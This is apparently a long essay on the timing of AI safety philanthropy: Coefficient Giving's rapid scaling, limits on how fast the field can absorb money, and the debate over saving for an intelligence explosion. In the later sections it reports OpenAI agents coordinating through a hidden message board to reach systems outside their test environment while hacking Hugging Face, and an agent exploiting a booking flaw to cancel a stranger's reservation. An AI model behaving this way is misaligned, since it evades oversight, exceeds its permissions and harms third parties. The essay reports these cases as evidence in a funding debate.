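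Mia Taylor and MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated this value as a fraction of the best possible future. Taylor estimated 0.21 for automation in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The estimates for 2027 are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a few people might seize control, and the estimates for 2045 are lower mainly because China or other authoritarian countries might have more influence. On these figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more than work aimed at 2035 to do the same amount of good.

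Forethought thinks that people who can start work at once may well achieve this but that funders probably can't, so it points funders toward later dates. If the field keeps growing by 10% to 25% a year, it will have roughly two to six times its present resources after eight more years, and funders may by then be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research under human control. Forethought admits that its figures are fragile and that estimating them on another day could have put the 2027 world first. It puts more weight on the general point that a funder should also ask how good the future would be if its work succeeded.

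In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for the less likely case that it comes late. Saving is best only if success is now very unlikely, enough preparation within a few decades could sharply raise the chance of success, other risks are low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. Spending quickly even though AGI will probably come late makes sense if research can't replace influence and influence quickly fades or becomes expensive.

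A rough calculation can combine probability and leverage. A funder who gives the 2027 world a 50% chance and the 2035 world a 20% chance considers the first 2.5 times as likely. A dollar invested at 5% for eight years grows to $1.48. By Forethought's estimates, the same reduction in takeover risk is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2035 world, so saving a dollar for that world multiplies its value by about 1.9 to 2.3. Spending for 2027 is still slightly better if each dollar reduces risk equally well in both worlds, but not if haste makes a dollar spent in 2027 at least 25% less effective.

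## How quickly can AI safety organizations put money to use?

Whether spending quickly makes each dollar less effective depends on the field's absorptive capacity. The spending formula treats this capacity as fixed, but funding can increase it, so money spent this year also helps the field use more next year. Coefficient Giving is testing this in practice on a large scale. It doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple them in 2026.

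### What money can and can't hurry

| What the work needs | What money can do quickly | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Buy it, often within days | Deciding what to run |
| Experienced researchers | Outbid their present employers | Training more of them |
| New researchers | Pay for courses and fellowships | Working under a good mentor |
| Founders and managers | Search widely and pay well | Learning to run a team |
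| Grantmakers | Hire temporary evaluators | Getting to know a field and its people |
| Credibility | Very little | Building a record of reliable work |

Suppose a lab has 30 researchers, each costing $500,000 a year including computing, and each can train one newcomer a year. The lab spends $15M in the first year, $30M in the second and up to $60M in the third, so a $100M gift lasts nearly three years even though the staff doubles every year. A $200M gift wouldn't help the lab grow faster in the first two years. The lab could spend faster by raising pay or buying more computing, but its research would probably grow by less than its costs.

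Money can attract experienced researchers quickly, but they often come from elsewhere in the same field. Resolution is a new organization for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The organization's announcement, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though without the equity that leading AI companies offer. Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, another alignment research group, and more researchers followed from both. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was the institute's chief scientist.

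These people already worked on AI safety, so the field gains only what they achieve at Resolution beyond what they would have achieved in their old jobs, plus the work of anyone who replaces them. Irving's colleagues had also run the Alignment Project, a £30M research program, so the field may have lost some grantmaking when they moved. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Well-paid jobs at groups he funds presumably make this harder.

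Recruits from AI companies are a clearer gain. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which describes top talent as the bottleneck, is a public call for people to found AI safety organizations. It is backed by talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and pitch days. Funders can pay for this kind of search, but a new founder still has to hire a team and learn to manage it.

Training programs are small compared with the funding now available. FAR.AI plans fellowships and internships for more than 20 people a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Employing 20 new researchers at $500,000 each would cost $10M a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing by about $650M this year, enough to employ 1,300 researchers for a year at that rate.

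Credibility is the hardest thing to buy because it takes years of reliable work. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends, started in 2022, and by 2025 the UK government and the *International AI Safety Report* had cited it. A group that starts in 2027 can't use money to make up for those years. In policy work, extra money from the wrong source can reduce a group's influence. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognizably European donors, and a conservative group benefits from having conservative donors.

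### How Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the organization committed $168M in 2024 and $351M in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organization expects to commit more than $1B in 2026. In August alone it committed $352M, slightly more than in all of 2025. In 2025, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40M over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a request for technical proposals.

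Much of the growth comes from larger grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20M for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant is the $160M for Resolution. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70M over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards, and $68M over three years for Epoch AI. The Epoch AI grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave the organization over the previous four years, and will help it roughly triple its capacity.

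Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10M for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks.

One reason for the hurry is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, though Coefficient Giving thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if it takes much longer. Coefficient Giving has a separate team planning for short timelines. The other reason is that new donors may soon enter the field, and organizations need time to prepare for their money.

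Coefficient Giving still can't spend as fast as it would like, and says the main obstacle is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its recruitment posts, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30M in the first year, and possibly more than $100M. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned to in a hiring round, and each unfilled position usually leaves that money unspent for another year.

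A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling, because that fund hires temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars in a month or two. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if these evaluators do the job well, and that the fund should stop if they do it badly. The commenter also named five organizations, including METR, that could each use another $10M.

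In reply, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker said a good organization might still be short of money because it wants other donors, its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or it is waiting for someone to review its plans. Most of the new staff's time would go to *active grantmaking*, which means identifying a gap, designing an organization to fill it and recruiting a founder. This takes far more time than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call to free up staff for it.

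The reply is convincing for new organizations, which a temporary evaluator can't create in a month, but less so for established ones waiting in a queue. Another commenter suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund why each group lacked money. This would take little effort and let others fund the groups that Coefficient Giving has no time to review.

Staff time may not always have been the only limit. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find few excellent projects ready to start. Coefficient Giving has since admitted it was slow to recognize how much more useful technical safety research had become as AI improved. The sixfold rise in commitments since 2024 shows that it has found many more grants it wants to make, partly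 because it now helps create them.

### Committed money and finished work

A $1B commitment may fund less than $1B of work in 2026. If Redwood Research and Epoch AI spend their grants evenly, they will use about $35M and $23M in the first year, or $58M of the $138M committed. The other $80M pays for later years. Until then, the grantees hold it if they receive it all at once, or the funder holds it if it pays in installments. An organization that is still hiring will spend even less at the start.

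The Resolution grant shows how a funder can allow for this. It has a base of $108M and another $52M that depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. If Resolution can't find enough good researchers, Coefficient Giving can use at least some of the $52M elsewhere. Paying all $160M at once would have given Resolution more security, but any money it couldn't use for its one purpose might have sat idle, when Coefficient Giving could have put it to many other uses.

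Multi-year grants are still useful under short timelines, because people rarely leave a good job for one with six months of funding. Money committed for later years lets a grantee hire this year, even if transformative AI arrives before the grantee spends it.

A gap between committed and granted money also appears in global health, where good programs are easier to identify. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient Giving had committed $1B to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. By November 30 it had funded 30 grants worth $373.4M, leaving more than 60% of the year's commitment ungranted.

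### Should donors give before the new money arrives?

KQED reports a rough estimate that the AI companies' wealth could lead to at least $37B a year in new philanthropy across all causes. If even a small part of that went to AI safety, an extra dollar there would achieve less. Reid makes the same argument about global health. Coefficient Giving's modeling suggests that funders do the most good when total funding is smooth over time, so a funder that expects a sharp rise should make some of its grants earlier.

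Organizations also need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks money received today is worth more than money received in two years. A dollar invested at a 5% real return grows by about 10% in two years. Waiting is therefore better only if the delay reduces what the money would achieve by less than 10%, which seems unlikely for a group that could start hiring now.

Early money can also increase how much money the field can use later. Suppose a $5M training program produces 50 researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. At $500,000 a year each, they can use $25M a year from other funders. The program is a bargain if that money arrives, but otherwise it adds 50 people to the competition for existing salaries. The field saw this kind of competition after FTX collapsed.

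The field's present and future donors could also lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz also hold large investments tied to AI. Another commenter suggested that money might matter less after a crash, since AI progress would probably have slowed. That may reassure a donor who cares about the overall outcome, but an organization that expanded expecting new gifts would still need money to pay its staff.

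An early donor may also be paying for something that others would have funded anyway. Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders share evaluations and costs, points out that a company's first investors get the most equity for their money, but every charitable donor would rather go last and save their money for projects that only they care about. If Anthropic's donors would fund the same laboratory in 2028, a donor who pays in 2026 buys only two years of earlier work. Those two years could be most of the value on short timelines, but they are worth much less on the expert panel's timelines.

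Smaller donors can avoid some of this by choosing grants that the largest funder won't make. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar of AI safety funding from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures turns down some promising groups, including some conservative ones. Many of the strongest grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The estimate comes from an organization that wants to advise more donors, and it predates the growth of 2026. The reasoning still applies to groups that need independence from their largest funder.

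### What haste can cost

Shorter investigations let a grantmaker approve more grants, but probably lead to more mistakes. Suppose a grantmaker makes ten equal grants a year and seven succeed, but at twice the speed, 12 out of 20 succeed. Working faster funds five more successes, but each dollar does 14% less good on average. This is worthwhile if the money would otherwise go unused. If the funder could instead invest it and spend it in 2035, a 14% loss would leave the earlier comparison between 2027 and 2035 roughly even.

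Coefficient Giving has not published figures on how its faster grants compare with earlier ones, so outsiders can't tell how large the loss is. It says it prioritizes impact over moving money and expects to keep rejecting good proposals.

Higher salaries are a more visible cost. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to pay more to compete for top talent. If every group raised salaries by 50% to recruit from the same pool, $150M would employ no more people than $100M did before. The extra pay is worthwhile to the extent that it attracts people from AI companies and other fields. Either way, higher salaries hurt groups without a rich backer. For MIRI, a 20% raise to keep staff from leaving would cost more than $900,000 a year.

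Money that is easy to get attracts people who want it for reasons other than AI safety. Lightcone Commons warns that applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, that few signs of quality are hard to fake, and that most philanthropists who try to give away many millions fall for grifters or drift into bureaucratic conformity. A grantmaker who decides in 12 days has less time to ask an applicant's former colleagues about them. That matters little for someone as well known as Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, but it would matter more for an unknown founder. Many of the founders Project Tailwind hopes to attract will have no record in AI safety.

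A poor grant can waste researchers' time, which may be a greater loss than the money. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that one of the most ambitious programs, the attempt to work out in detail how neural networks compute their answers, was probably bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work. Others would dispute this, but if he is right, the main loss was years of work by scarce researchers, which no amount of funding could have recovered.

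Fast growth can also leave an organization dependent on the funder who paid for it. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. Epoch AI's new grant averages almost $23M a year, nearly three times MIRI's whole budget, and few donors could replace it. FAR.AI's commitments came from several funders, so it could lose one and keep most of its staff. The risk of losing a main funder may be the best reason for an operating nonprofit to accept a large grant more slowly than the funder offers it. The Center on Long-Term Risk allowed nine months to find a new funder, which would be optimistic for an organization ten times its size.

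### Can funders spend faster without more grantmakers?

The simplest way to speed up funding is to shorten the application process. Lightcone Commons claims that an average charitable application takes more than six months. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* was a call for about $10M of work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The foundation asked for an application that takes under an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

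In *regranting*, a funder gives other people a budget to make grants. Resolution plans to use a small part of its base grant this way, to fund alignment research elsewhere and shared services that it relies on. Resolution knows the research well, but it will be judging groups that compete with it for staff.

Lightcone Commons has many evaluators assess potential grants, and it has decided its first round. Evaluators can recommend any organization, even one that hasn't applied, and funders see nearly all the evaluations before they commit anything. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round, which reduces the advantage of waiting for the other to commit first. For example, funders giving $9M and $1M would pay $450,000 and $50,000 toward a $500,000 grant.

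Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders let them allocate, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who allocates $10M would earn $200,000, enough to attract people who wouldn't do the work unpaid. The weakness is that the fee depends on funders' trust and is the same whether the grants succeed or fail. Funders can check past recommendations, but the results of research grants may take years to appear.

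Funders can also give computing power directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on models that anyone can download. Credits are hard to misuse and researchers can start using them at once, but giving away $10M would take at least 200 awards. For the Alignment Project, the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for startups. This arrangement suits companies with spare computing power but no grantmaking staff.

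Prizes pay for a result, so the funder doesn't have to choose who will achieve it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10M for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100M trying to win it, but the contest lasted from 1996 to 2004. The US defense research agency DARPA got results faster with its desert race for driverless cars. No vehicle finished in 2004, but five did the following year.

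Those contests had clear criteria for winning. A funder could offer similar prizes in AI safety for proving a theorem or breaking a published safeguard, but hardly for showing that a superhuman AI is safe, because nobody agrees on what would count as success. Competitors also have to pay their own costs until they win, which favors companies and rich universities over independent researchers.

An *advance market commitment* is a promise to subsidize a product that doesn't yet exist or that few can afford, if someone supplies it to an agreed standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5B for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries, and by 2020 the program had helped immunize more than 150 million children. AI safety funders might make a similar promise to buy independent audits or monitoring software. This would work best for a product that is nearly ready, as some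 of those vaccines were, because a developer starting from nothing may need more time than short timelines allow.

Prizes and advance commitments let a funder keep its money invested until someone delivers, which appeals to funders that want to keep their capital but makes these tools a poor way to spend down quickly. They also need experts to define the target and judge the entries, so they only partly replace grantmakers. For the next year or two, larger renewals for proven groups and shared evaluation look like the fastest ways to move money without many new staff.

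### Results so far

The best-known result of 2026 came from Redwood Research. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach. Smith reports that Redwood had received $36M from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger says the infrastructure Redwood provides would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

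This is good evidence for having funded Redwood early, because OpenAI chose it for expertise that took years to build. If the incident had happened before anyone funded such a group, an emergency grant could not have created one in time. The case is little evidence about the latest grant of more than $70M, which came too late to have paid for the investigation.

Other results also come from older, mostly smaller grants. Coefficient Giving helped pay for Cybench and LAB-Bench, tests that developers and government institutes use to check new models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. MATS, a training program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Some of those alumni would have done so without the program, and the figure doesn't measure how useful their work has been.

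It is too early to judge the largest grants of 2026 by the research they fund. Resolution's grant can be judged sooner, because the additional $52M depends partly on whether it can hire. If Resolution qualifies for that money soon, and mostly with people who were not already working on AI safety, the field can absorb more than its critics expect. But if it hires from other safety groups to qualify, funders will have paid out money faster than the field has grown.

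## Should donors save their money for an intelligence explosion?

A funder that can't find enough researchers and grantmakers could wait until AI systems can do those jobs. MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI progress could speed up, argued in a podcast on July 30, 2026 that large donors should invest most of their money now and give it away during the intelligence explosion.

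Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* describes the conversation as an informal discussion of early-stage research. At the end of November, Forethought's list of MacAskill's articles, *William MacAskill*, still included no paper on the subject.

### The argument for saving

MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect extraordinary investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that the market hasn't priced this in. At a 5% real return, a fund takes 47 years to grow tenfold. Growing tenfold in three years requires a return of about 115% a year, and growing a hundredfold requires about 364%.

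MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period in which AI is transforming the world and donors can still affect the result. They think donors should spend most philanthropic money then, rather than treat AGI as a deadline. In models such as Cook and Corlouer's, by contrast, money has no value after AGI arrives.

AI labor would make that period so valuable. AI systems that can fully replace human workers would remove the hiring limit that makes organizations hard to expand. A donor could direct this labor to research in biodefense, information security and interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally), and in neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics, which asks how to value the number and welfare of future people. MacAskill and Davidson call this "differential intellectual development".

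Cheap thinking would also change relative prices. They expect that, for a while, donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains". They also discuss the danger that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor could presumably pay to widen access.

The gains from higher returns and cheaper labor multiply. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year today, including computing, so a donor's $1B pays for 2,000 years of research. If the money grows tenfold and AI does the same work for a tenth of the price, the donor can buy 200,000 years of research.

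Saving is better than giving now if:

growth of the money × chance it is still useful × value of a later dollar relative to a dollar today > 1

If the money grows tenfold and has a 50% chance of still being useful, saving matches giving now if a later dollar does a fifth as much good as a dollar today. If the money grows a hundredfold, at the same odds, a fiftieth is enough. The argument for saving can therefore hold even if donors are quite pessimistic about any one of its other premises, as long as the money really grows this much.

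### What they would still fund now

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026), a reply from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, quotes him listing three options: ordinary donations, investing to give more later, and spending now on whatever will let the donor give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the third option will often look best. He estimates that today's good opportunities total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

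Will MacAskill had already argued for early preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. It lists challenges that people can't always leave to future AI systems and proposes things to do about them today.

MacAskill and Davidson also make an exception for work with long lead times. Forum commenter Denkenberger added the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics rises sharply close to AGI, so this work should be finished well before then. AI workers could later design the crop trials faster, but the plants would still need a season to grow.

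They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. *We need unhobbled donors*, a LessWrong essay, urges individuals and small grantmakers to give early. Its author expects the new AI wealth to arrive slowly and unevenly, and wants small donors to start neglected projects that the largest funders won't.

The pair also discuss the risk that donors' values will change if they save for a long time. If 10% of donors drift away each year, as Dickens estimated for individuals, 27% will have done so after three years. That is a serious loss, but small compared with a tenfold return. They suggest, among other remedies, irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This would stop donors from spending the money on themselves, but the people who run the foundation could still ignore the donor's wishes, as Aaron Diamond's associates did.

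### Will a saver's share of giving grow?

Manifund mainly objects that total giving will grow faster than AI investments. The people most likely to become large donors already hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies. If those shares rise tenfold, these people can give ten times as much. Many have also promised donations that they can't yet make.

In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1B this year provides half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1B has become $10B, the $100B a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown, to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will have fallen from 50% to about 1%. If impact is simply proportional to this share, giving now does about 50 times as much good.

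The example compares giving in one field with $100B a year that will go to many. A donor with $1B can account for half of this year's giving only in a single field such as AI safety, since Americans alone give hundreds of billions of dollars a year to charity. The $100B a year is also a very high figure. In August, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicted that stock market listings would free well over $100B in pledged shares in total, not per year. Even the roughly $260B that Anthropic, its employees and its founders have promised, valued at late-November prices, would last less than three years at $100B a year.

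Under more cautious assumptions, that $260B grows tenfold to $2.6 trillion, and its owners give away 5% a year, with a tenth of their gifts going to the saver's field. The field would then receive an extra $13B a year.

| Case | Saver gives | Others in the field give | Saver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $1B | $1B | 50% |
| Later, with only today's donors, whose money has also grown tenfold | $10B | $10B | 50% |
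| Later, with $13B a year from new donors as well | $10B | $23B | 30% |
| Later, with Manifund's $1 trillion a year | $10B | About $1 trillion | 1% |

Saving doesn't increase a donor's share of the funding if every other donor's money grows just as fast, and new donors reduce that share. But in the cautious version, saving is better if the later year matters at least 1.7 times as much as this one. MacAskill would surely say that a year of the intelligence explosion matters far more than that.

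The share model also assumes that a field achieves the same total good in a year however much it spends, so doubling everyone's giving achieves nothing. AI labor might make this less true. If the field can hire as many AI workers as it can pay for, extra money should lose its effectiveness more slowly, so part of the disagreement about shares is about whether the field can do this. If the value of a dollar falls only with the square root of total spending, the saver's $10B does about 2.5 times as much good as $1B today in the cautious version, but giving now is still more than twice as good with Manifund's $1 trillion.

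The value of saving also depends on when Anthropic's donors can sell their shares. If the explosion begins in early 2027, most of them will still be unable to sell, and a saver with shares they can sell will be one of the few large donors able to give. But that saver's investments will have had only a few months to grow.

MacAskill and Davidson themselves list crowding out by new money among the reasons not to save. They add that overspending could attract grifters or distort the field, and that a richer world may offer worse opportunities. The danger of overspending is also a reason not to rush money out in 2026, but a far larger sum spent during the explosion would attract more grifters, and donors would have less time to spot them.

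### When is the outcome settled?

Mowshowitz thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. In *AI #181* (Mowshowitz, August 2026), he calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time savers are ready to give, people will either be dead or have lost, or they will be winning. If they are winning, funding will be abundant and the best chances to influence events will be gone. He accepts that donors can hedge across different futures and that people can save for their own use. But he thinks investing in AI to give later is a bad bet, partly because it may speed up the problem.

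MacAskill's argument depends on a possibility that Mowshowitz leaves out, a period when AI workers are available and money can still change the outcome. If there is only a 5% chance that savings will be useful in such a period, then even if they grow tenfold, saving is worthwhile only if a later dollar does at least twice as much good as a dollar today. If the chance is 50%, with the same growth, a later dollar needs to do only a fifth as much good as a dollar today.

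The length of this period matters almost as much as its probability. A donor with $10B who has three years to give it away must give about $280M a month, less than the record $352M that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. If the period lasts six months, the donor must give $1.7B a month, nearly five times that record. The high returns also have to come before the outcome is settled. If a fund has only doubled by then, growing tenfold later makes no difference.

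Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes part of the dispute to different goals. In Carol N's account, MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary so widely in quality that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who believes this can worry relatively less about a disaster happening before the money is spent. The way to steer toward a very good future may also become clearer during the intelligence explosion.

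MacAskill's estimates for Forethought show how much this view can change the answer. For automation in 2027, he estimated that a future without a takeover would be 4.4% as good as the best possible one. If a future with a takeover is worth nothing, eliminating a 20% risk of takeover does only as much good as raising that 4.4% to 5.5%. Denkenberger complained that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast.

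This reasoning is of little use to donors whose main aim is to prevent a takeover, as much AI safety work tries to do, because their money has to take effect before the danger has passed. Even donors who want to improve the futures that people survive to see may have to act early, because a small group could seize control during the intelligence explosion and determine what those futures look like.

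### Will the investments still be worth something?

Saving also requires that stock markets and property rights keep working through the upheaval. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a hundredfold return would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the world's yearly output at current market prices. A government might tax such gains heavily, take over the company or limit what its shareholders can sell. MacAskill and Davidson expect the patent system to stop making sense once cognitive labor is abundant. They are therefore relying on shares to survive changes that would make patents useless.

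The returns are uncertain. One commenter on Manifund's post argued that if outsize returns were easy to get, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a rival to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. Another commenter pointed out that obvious choices such as Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had beaten the wider stock market by a lot in the past couple of years. The first commenter agreed, and owned as many such investments as possible, but said that this is very different from knowing the future return.

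The commenter is right, and an average can make the bet look safer than it is. If a fund has a 10% chance of growing a hundredfold and otherwise loses everything, its average return is tenfold, but nine times out of ten the donor will have nothing to give.

### Can donors trust AI workers with the task?

MacAskill suggests that a donor could "offload" running a foundation to an aligned AI. Manifund replies that waiting for more capable AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still have power, and expand the use of AI for good while people can still control it.

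Manifund's objection is strongest for alignment research. Donors fund this research because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems trustworthy, so they can't assume that such systems will choose the right research and report it honestly. People can reduce this problem by checking the work, but some work is harder to check. They can test a patch for a security flaw, but there is no agreed test for a theory in population ethics. The fields on MacAskill and Davidson's list therefore differ in how soon a donor could safely leave them to AI.

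Experience in 2026 doesn't support handing a foundation over to AI agents soon. The Next Web reports that in the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board before they reached systems outside their test environment. Mowshowitz describes a smaller case in Australia, where a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the booking of the person at the front. The man asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. An agent that behaved the same way while controlling a grant budget could do much more damage.

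Donors can already pay for AI labor that people direct. Mowshowitz notes that John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research, has found in recent months that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, meaningfully speeds up his work. Most organizations still spend little on AI. According to Ramp, a company that handles business spending, the median firm spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July 2026, while the median among the top 1% of firms was $7,400. A nonprofit with 100 staff that matched that top 1% median would spend $740,000 a month, or about $8.9M a year. That would be a large increase for most AI safety groups, but it wouldn't use up a large donor's fortune.

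Cheaper AI labor also helps the companies whose progress safety work has to match. If they use it to do a hundred times as much research on making AI more capable, donors who buy a hundred times as much safety research will only keep pace. A donor who spends earlier, when AI workers are worse and more expensive, might gain a larger lead for safety with less money.

### Learning that money can't speed up

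MacAskill worries that his whole argument may fail if expanding philanthropy well requires learning from the real world one step at a time. A donor who hires more AI workers can run more independent tests at once, but five three-month tests still take 15 months if each depends on the result of the previous one.

Manifund thinks much of philanthropy is like this. An organization has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and build trust among its staff and legitimacy with outsiders. Funders also need to see how past grants turned out before they can choose better ones. Manifund thinks that moving quickly from small gifts to huge ones doesn't work that well. It names MacKenzie Scott, the billionaire who has given away large sums quickly, as the classic example, but gives no evidence about how her grants turned out.

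Redwood Research's part in the Hugging Face investigation is better evidence. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days working at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. A donor could have paid for AI systems to do analysis that week, but OpenAI would have had little reason to let a stranger's AI inspect its systems.

Manifund sees little difference between ordinary donations and the preparation that MacAskill favors, because organizations take time to build. A grant that keeps a research group running this year also gives donors a more experienced group to fund in 2028. This is true of many grants to AI safety organizations but not of all charity, since buying a malaria net, for example, doesn't help a donor spend more money well during an intelligence explosion.

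### How much should a large donor give before 2030?

According to Manifund, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund puts the figure at 30–50%. For a donor with $10B, MacAskill's estimate comes to about $170M a year from 2027 to 2029, and Manifund's to $1B–1.7B a year.

A private foundation normally couldn't spend as little as 5% over the three years, because the law would require it to spend roughly 15%, and more if its investments soared. A foundation that grew from $10B to $100B would then have to spend almost $5B a year.

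MacAskill's estimate that the field can currently use only a few hundred million dollars more looks too low. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments grew by about $650M this year, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate unless much of that money turns out to be wasted.

Manifund's percentage, however, can't work for every donor at once. If everyone who has promised Anthropic shares followed it, they would give $26B to $43B a year from 2027 to 2029, compared with the roughly $1B that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even 5% of those promises would be $4.3B a year. A high percentage makes most sense for the first large donors whose money is available, and the right percentage falls as others join them.

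Manifund also considers political spending. It expects candidates and their supporters to spend $20B on the 2026 US election and probably much more in 2028, and thinks wise leaders in government would be extremely valuable during the intelligence explosion. US charities may not support candidates, so donors can do this only with their own money, not money in a foundation or donor-advised fund. Manifund also half-seriously proposes buying Hampshire College and giving $100M to Manifund's own regranting program. It therefore benefits if donors give sooner.

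The largest funder in the field is already giving ahead of the new donors in global health. Mowshowitz reported in *Monthly Roundup #45* (2026) that Coefficient Giving's $1B for GiveWell's recommendations is a one-off surge, up from $175M a year. He thinks this is better than holding the money if Coefficient Giving couldn't otherwise find enough good uses for it, but he worries that such a large jump will create bad incentives.

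An operating nonprofit has little reason to save like a donor, since it might lose the researchers who could later direct AI workers and check their output. It can instead start using AI labor on its current budget and learn which tasks it can safely delegate. If donors who saved start giving during an intelligence explosion, it could then put their money to use much sooner than a nonprofit that still had to learn this.

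## What should the unspent money be invested in?

Most endowments hold a broad mix of stocks and bonds. Some AI safety donors instead own shares in AI companies, including companies whose products they fear, so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly. This reason can hold even if AI shares earn no more on average than other stocks. MacAskill and Davidson give a different reason for such investments, which is that they may grow 10- to 100-fold.

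### Owning shares in what a fund opposes

*Mission hedging* means choosing investments that pay most when the charitable need is greatest. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017) introduced the term and a formal model of it. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, might own more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money to respond.

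The model has three steps:

1. The foundation divides its endowment among different assets.
2. An outside shock changes both the amount of harm in the world and the value of the assets.
3. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm.

Hedging helps only if an extra dollar does more good when there is more harm. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit meets this condition, because with twice as many smokers the same money helps twice as many people. Protecting a habitat also meets it if losing the last part is much worse than losing the first.

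Suppose the foundation moves a dollar from asset k to asset j. If m is the good that its last dollar will do, and r_j and r_k are the two returns, the expected gain is:

E[m] × E[r_j − r_k] + Cov(m, r_j − r_k)

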